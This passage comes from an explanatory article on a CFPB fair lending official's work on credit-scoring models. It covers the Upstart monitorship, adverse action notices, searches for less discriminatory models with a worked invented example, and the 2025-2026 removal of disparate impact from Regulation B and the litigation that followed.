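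In September 2022 the monitor reported finding an alternative model that would have reduced the disparity and would probably have met Upstart's business needs. Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended that the company run the same search on later versions. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a fairer model could acceptably lose.

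In a hypothetical case, Upstart's model scores 80 on a scale of accuracy, with a likely range of 78 to 82, and a fairer model scores 79. The monitor would treat the fairer model as good enough because 79 is inside that range. Upstart would measure the difference between the two models directly and could reject the fairer one if the one-point loss was statistically reliable.

Upstart had a reasonable technical point, since two models tested on the same applicants can differ reliably even when each one's score is uncertain. The company also depends on investors who care about accuracy. But a reliable difference can be too small to matter. The monitor found an alternative model "essentially indistinguishable" from Upstart's at predicting default, though Upstart's model also had to predict early repayment. The monitor warned that lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt fairer models under Upstart's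 standard, but accepted that a court might side with the company.

The monitoring ended in March 2024 with this dispute unresolved. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. For example, it agreed to look for a fairer model whenever a protected group's approval rate was significantly lower than the comparison group's and less than 90% of it. The monitor had tested later versions of the model than the one in Ficklin's post, so its findings do not refute the 2019 figures, but they do show that those figures left many questions unanswered.

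### The 2020 post on reasons for refusal

Ficklin's other post on credit models, the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, was about adverse action notices. The archived copy shows no authors. *CFPB says creditors must provide reasons for taking adverse action* (2022), by four lawyers at Goodwin (Dempsey, Burlingham and colleagues), attributes the post to Ficklin alone. The reference list of *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), a machine-learning paper, names Ficklin, Tom Pahl and Paul Watkins. The longer list is more likely to be right, because the lawyers may have mentioned only the best-known author, and the researchers would have had no reason to add two names.

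The post appeared on July 7, 2020. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB publishes blog post on providing adverse action notices* (2020) noted that the bureau's post mostly repeated its latest fair lending report. Whole paragraphs on adverse action notices match CFPB's *Fair Lending Report of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection, April 2020* (2020), which includes a signed message from Ficklin.

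With an old-fashioned scorecard, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by arithmetic. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes two methods that the official commentary on Regulation B offers as examples. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who scored at or just above the passing mark. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. If an applicant gets 20 points for payment history against an average of 45, and 30 points for existing debt against an average of 40, payment history is the main reason.

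This fails when the effect of one factor depends on the others. A model might accept people with short job histories and people with high debts, but refuse those who have both. An applicant with both could qualify by changing either one, so it is unclear which is the main reason for the refusal. A real model may contain thousands of such combinations. Software can estimate how much each factor contributed, but the estimate may be wrong.

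Ficklin and her co-authors thought that Regulation B had "built-in flexibility" that could help. A lender must give specific reasons, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or how the factor relates to creditworthiness. It may also describe the factors its model used even if they do not appear on the government's sample forms.

Both points are correct, but they only help a lender that already knows which factors were decisive. The post acknowledged this limit in passing, and the bureau later added a note calling its description of the law incomplete. The harder problems appear in the post's list of topics that the bureau wanted to explore:

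- how to identify the main reasons, given that the example methods date from 1982
- how accurate the tools for explaining complex models are
- how to state the reasons so that they are true to the model and make sense to consumers

The bureau soon also asked for outside comments on whether it should clarify how ECOA applies to AI, in a request quoted in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*.

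### The bureau's priorities and her own

Dempsey and colleagues contrasted the 2020 post with the "ominous tone" of the bureau's guidance two years later, and noted that the post dated from the previous administration. This suggests that Ficklin was writing what her superiors wanted, and a good deal of evidence supports that. Kraninger, the director at the time, called innovation "one of my key priorities". Watkins co-wrote both posts, which promoted his office's programs. The 2020 post recommended two of those programs because they offered companies a "legal safe harbor". After the 2018 reorganization, an invitation to talk was also one of the few things Ficklin could still offer lenders on the subject.

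This explanation is incomplete, because the bureau published its request for information and issued the first Upstart letter in 2017 under Cordray, when Ficklin's office still had its enforcement attorneys. By her own account, she led the talks with Upstart in that period, though she said so in a report published under Mulvaney, when being associated with innovation did her no harm. But she had worked at Fannie Mae on lending to people with thin credit files long before either man ran the bureau. In her April 2020 message she singled out cash-flow data from bank accounts, which bears directly on whether such people can repay, and did not mention education.

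The balance between promise and risk changed. The 2017 request set out the dangers at length, and in 2018 Ficklin's office still wanted the bureau to examine how outside companies' scoring models worked. The 2019 post mentioned "significant potential risks" only when describing the earlier request, then detailed a company's favorable results. The 2020 post acknowledged the risk of discrimination, then discussed ways to reduce legal uncertainty.

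Ficklin's interest in reaching people without credit scores was probably her own. Kraninger and Watkins seem more likely to have driven the move from a staff letter that the bureau could revoke at will to formal safe harbors. Ficklin doesn't separate that goal from the policy change in the messages she signed during these years, and a career official who doubted her agency's policy would be unlikely to say so on its blog.

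## Telling lenders to test their models, 2021 to 2024, and what followed

The CFPB's message on credit models changed after Rohit Chopra became director in October 2021. According to American Banker's *CFPB reiterates skepticism of AI in fair-lending report*, Chopra had already warned companies against relying too heavily on machine learning in lending decisions when Ficklin raised the same concern in May 2022.

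Ficklin wrote in her message in the *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2022) that she was "skeptical of claims that advanced algorithms are the cure-all for bias" in loan decisions and pricing. She also said she was encouraged by special purpose credit programs, which lenders may set up under ECOA for groups that have trouble getting credit.

The 2020 post on AI was meant to make lenders less anxious about using the technology, but from 2022 the bureau wanted them to prove that their models were lawful. The two positions did not contradict each other.

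### Two circulars on reasons for refusal

The bureau began with adverse action notices. On May 26, 2022, it issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, a policy statement addressed to every agency that enforces consumer finance law. Circulars create no new legal duties. The bureau said that a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal even if its model is too complex for it to identify them, and that it may not use a model that leaves it unable to give accurate reasons. The bureau also said that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defense.

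A footnote dealt with the software that lenders use to explain complex models. The bureau wrote that such tools only approximate the model, so a lender has to check that the approximation is accurate, and that with some models it may not be able to. In 2020 the bureau had said only that it hoped to explore the accuracy of these tools with industry.

The bureau also added a note to the top of the 2020 post, calling it "an incomplete description" of the notice requirements and directing readers to the circular. The two documents agree more than the note implies, because the circular keeps the flexibility the post described, although mostly in footnotes. They differ mainly on lenders that cannot tell which factors decided a model's result. The CFPB offered these lenders discussions and a possible safe harbor in 2020 but told them in 2022 not to use such models.

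The second circular, 2023-03, came out in September 2023 and dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the government's sample forms. A lender may not tick the nearest box if the real reason is something else. The CFPB (2024) gave the example of a lender whose model rejects an applicant because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops would need to say more than "purchasing history", and might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

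Chris Willis, a lawyer who represents lenders, objected to this level of detail in a *FinReg Frontier* podcast (Willis, 2025). He argued that it conflicts with the general reasons on the sample forms, and that telling a failed applicant exactly what gave them away helps organized fraudsters do better the next day. The bureau had good support for its position on accuracy, because the instructions for the forms already warned lenders against ticking the closest factor. Willis has a stronger case on detail, because the sample reasons are broad and the bureau itself wrote only that vaguer wording would "likely" fall short.

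Neither circular names Ficklin. Her own contribution came between the two, in a conference room.

### The statement of March 30, 2023

She was speaking on a panel at the annual conference of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which campaigns for lending in poor and minority neighborhoods. NCRC's *CFPB Puts Lenders & FinTechs On Notice* quotes her as calling "rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives" a critical part of managing fair lending compliance. "I worry that firms may sometimes shortchange this key component of testing," she added.

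She wanted lenders to test their models regularly for disparate treatment and disparate impact, and to update a model when they found a fairer version. She also wanted them to look at how they used the models, including "cutoffs and thresholds, and other overlays". A model normally produces a score, and the lender chooses the cutoff below which it refuses people. The lender may also add overlays, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy whatever their score.

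Brad Blower, NCRC's general counsel, wrote that an agency had for the first time made clear that lenders have an "affirmative duty" to monitor and refine their models. Ficklin's quoted words are more careful, calling the search for fairer models critical to compliance management, the internal system a lender uses to stay within the law. The disparate impact test can make a lender liable for passing up a fairer model, but it doesn't obviously oblige the lender to look for one. Blower justified the duty by arguing that only the lender can search in time, since applicants cannot see the model or its data and regulators usually arrive after the harm.

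Willis said that before Ficklin's speech, lenders had not thought of the search as a required part of fair lending testing. He traced the bureau's later demands to the speech, though he misdated it to 2022. He thought a speech to consumer advocates was "not a very official way" to announce a new expectation.

### How a search works

Suppose a lender uses a model, A, that approves 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from another. The numbers here are invented. A search might go like this:

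1. The lender writes down what the model is for and how it will judge success. Here the purpose is to predict default. To measure accuracy, the lender takes many pairs of past borrowers, one who repaid and one who defaulted, and counts how often the model gives the better score to the one who repaid. Guessing would score 50%.
2. It measures the gap between groups. Dividing 42 by 60 gives a ratio of 0.70. Outside mortgages the lender usually has to estimate who belongs to which group.
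3. It builds alternatives. Staff can drop or replace inputs by hand and retrain the model. Automated "debiasing" software does this on a larger scale. One common method trains the model to minimize its prediction error plus a penalty for the gap between groups. With no penalty, the software produces A. As the penalty rises, it produces versions with smaller gaps and, sooner or later, more errors.
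4. It compares the results.

| Model | First group approved | Second group approved | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 80.0% |
| B | 58% | 49% | 0.84 | 79.7% |
| C | 52% | 50% | 0.96 | 74.0% |

The lender can reject C, which is much worse at predicting default. B is harder to reject. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, B approves 20 fewer than A from the first and 70 more from the second, so the lender makes 50 more loans overall. If those loans perform about as well as the rest, the lender has little business reason to keep A.

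The cutoffs and overlays could still undo much of the improvement, and a lender that tested only the model would miss this. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than a year, which removes 10 of the 580 people B approved in the first group and 60 of the 490 in the second. That leaves 570 and 430, a ratio of 0.75, and more than half of the improvement is lost.

The bureau did not set a ratio that was good enough. Under the 90% threshold that Upstart accepted from its monitor, even B would call for another search.

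### Objections from lenders

According to NCRC, some lenders argued that they needed to examine only a model's inputs. If every input relates to creditworthiness, they reasoned, the model has a legitimate business purpose and the lender doesn't need to do anything more. But a business purpose satisfies only the second step of the test. B would still exist even if every input in A were a reasonable predictor of default.

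Cost and accuracy are more serious worries. An opinion piece in American Banker conceded that searches had "historically been cumbersome" and could produce less accurate models, but argued that newer tools quickly find several alternatives that are fairer and equally accurate. They sometimes do, but whether a model like B exists depends on the lender's data. The dispute between Upstart and its monitor also shows that people comparing the same two models can disagree about whether the loss of accuracy matters.

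The same author wrote that lenders also held back because they feared that finding a fairer model would look like an admission of wrongdoing with the old one. This fear seems reasonable, since the availability of a fairer model could make the old one unlawful. The author wanted regulators to declare that finding such a model is not, by itself, evidence of past wrongdoing.

### The missing guidance

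Consumer groups liked what Ficklin said but wanted it in writing. NCRC and its allies had been asking for guidance on these searches since December 2020. Nine months after Blower welcomed her statement, he and Rust, a colleague at the Consumer Federation of America, complained that the bureau still had not issued any. Their article, *The CFPB Has An Opportunity to Greatly Advance the Ethical and Non-Discriminatory* (2024), called her remarks "helpful" but verbal. Lenders did not know when they had to search, which methods were acceptable or how large a disparity had to be before it counted. Blower and Rust thought that large banks and risk-takers would go ahead anyway while smaller lenders stayed out. Consumer Reports' *Consumer groups call on CFPB to protect consumers from discriminatory algorithms* also asked the bureau to explain how to tell whether an alternative was viable.

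Blower and Rust suggested that the bureau feared trade associations would sue, as they had over other rules. More speculatively, they wondered whether the bureau thought reassuring lenders was not its job, or worried that lenders would adjust their models to fall just inside any published threshold. They proposed that the bureau publish anonymous examples from its examinations, which would be hard to challenge in court or to game.

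The bureau did put the expectation in writing that June. In its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024), it wrote that robust testing should include both searching for fairer models and adopting them, by "manual or automated techniques". But this was one sentence in an annual report, and it left the questions about methods and thresholds open.

### What examiners did

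According to the 2024 report, the bureau began 28 fair lending examinations or targeted reviews in 2023, three fewer than in 2021. It referred 18 matters to the Justice Department, up from two in 2021.

That jump is poor evidence of a campaign against algorithms. The bureau's descriptions of the 18 referrals include redlining (avoiding minority neighborhoods), discrimination against people on public assistance, predatory targeting, unequal pricing exceptions and discrimination in credit cards, but none mentions a scoring model. In one of the year's two public actions under ECOA, the bureau ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million for intentionally discriminating against Armenian Americans.

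The work on models happened out of public view, in instructions to lenders that the bureau did not name. It told them to:

- document the business needs that each scoring model serves, and the standard for judging whether it meets them
- test the models for disparities and record how they would weigh these against the business needs
- set up a process for considering a range of less discriminatory models
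- test and validate their methods for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices

These closely resemble what Ficklin asked for in March 2023. Her office had lost its role in running examinations in 2019, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance was due to her.

In her July 2024 interview with American Banker, she said the bureau had built the skills for this work through a supervision technology program set up six years earlier. Its data scientists, designers and software engineers now worked "hand-in-glove with attorneys and examiners". In credit card examinations they had evaluated automated models, including some that companies marketed as AI. She called tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact "nuts and bolts", and said the bureau itself could now explore using open-source debiasing software to look for alternative models with comparable accuracy and smaller disparities.

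### Return to Fannie Mae

Ficklin gave that interview because she was leaving the CFPB. On July 12, Hollier (2024) reported in *Fannie to Get a 'New' Head of Fair Lending* that she was going back to Fannie Mae after 15 years away, where she became fair lending officer. Chopra said that her leadership had "shaped the CFPB's fair lending program from the agency's beginning", which was true. She had served under seven permanent and acting directors.

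She declined to discuss a pending bureau lawsuit but said she had always believed the ECOA regulations were "on point" and that she couldn't predict what the courts might do.

She does not appear to have made any public statement since then about her work at Fannie Mae or the later changes to the law. It is unclear whether she still holds the post.

### The bureau's last word on fairer models

On January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump's second inauguration, the bureau published its most detailed findings on credit models in *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). According to a summary on Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a blog run by Willis's firm, examiners had found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants at certain credit card lenders, and concluded that some scoring models contributed to the gaps. They told the lenders to search for alternatives.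 Some car lenders used models with more than a thousand variables and had kept inputs without assessing how much each one added to accuracy. These lenders also had not done enough to ensure that the reasons in their adverse action notices were accurate.

By then, examiners had been running their own searches where lenders had not. The blog predicted that the basic principles would probably survive the change of administration, but they lasted only a few months.

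### Disparate impact leaves Regulation B

In 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability. That May the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including Circular 2022-03. The correction on Ficklin's 2020 post therefore now directs readers to a circular that is no longer in force. In December the bureau reported that it had closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact. The bureau said it would concentrate on cases with "direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination and identified victims", according to Orrick's *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight*.

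On November 13, 2025, the bureau proposed rewriting Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reported that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule appeared on April 22, 2026, and took effect on July 21. It removes disparate impact from the regulation, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricts special purpose credit programs.

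The bureau said it wanted to clarify what ECOA requires. Its legal argument starts from the fact that the Supreme Court has not found disparate impact claims available under every antidiscrimination law, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) explained. The argument is respectable, since ECOA's text never mentions effects. The executive order also makes a moral argument that the doctrine pushes businesses to consider race to avoid being sued.

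In the invented search, the lender picks B over A partly because of its results by race, and 20 fewer people per 1,000 in the first group get loans. Someone who accepts the order's reasoning would call that racial balancing. A defender of the search would reply that B can score people without using their race, and that a lender who knows about B and keeps A is turning away good customers for no business reason.

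The rule's three subjects do not include adverse action notices. Lenders with opaque models no longer have the bureau's explanation of their duty to give specific reasons for adverse actions, but ECOA still requires them to give those reasons.

Other agencies followed in August 2026. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Seven agencies then rescinded their 2022 guidance encouraging special purpose credit programs, according to Volkova (2026) in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*. Ficklin had found these programs encouraging in 2022.

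### The challenge in court

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the bureau in federal court in Massachusetts over all three changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* called it the second suit against the rule. The Legal Defense Fund, which had helped arrange the monitoring of Upstart, is helping represent the plaintiffs.

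The plaintiffs argue that the old rules had reduced discrimination for half a century and are still necessary. Rouzer's (2026) press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, quotes a lawyer for the plaintiffs who said that discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products". According to the release, the old discouragement rule had stopped lenders from choosing to keep branches and advertising out of Black neighborhoods.

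The bureau's reading may not prevail. Shortly before the rule change, Raman, Welch and colleagues noted in *Key Takeaways From Fair Lending 2025* that courts had interpreted ECOA to cover disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig wrote in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it was unclear whether courts would now accept the bureau's view. Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Massachusetts penalized a lender partly for failing to test its AI models for disparate impact.

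Raman and colleagues advised lenders to consider continuing such tests, while also watching for disparities against groups that have historically been better off. Willis had given similar advice in April 2025 because the time limit for ECOA claims is five years, so a later administration could examine loans made now.
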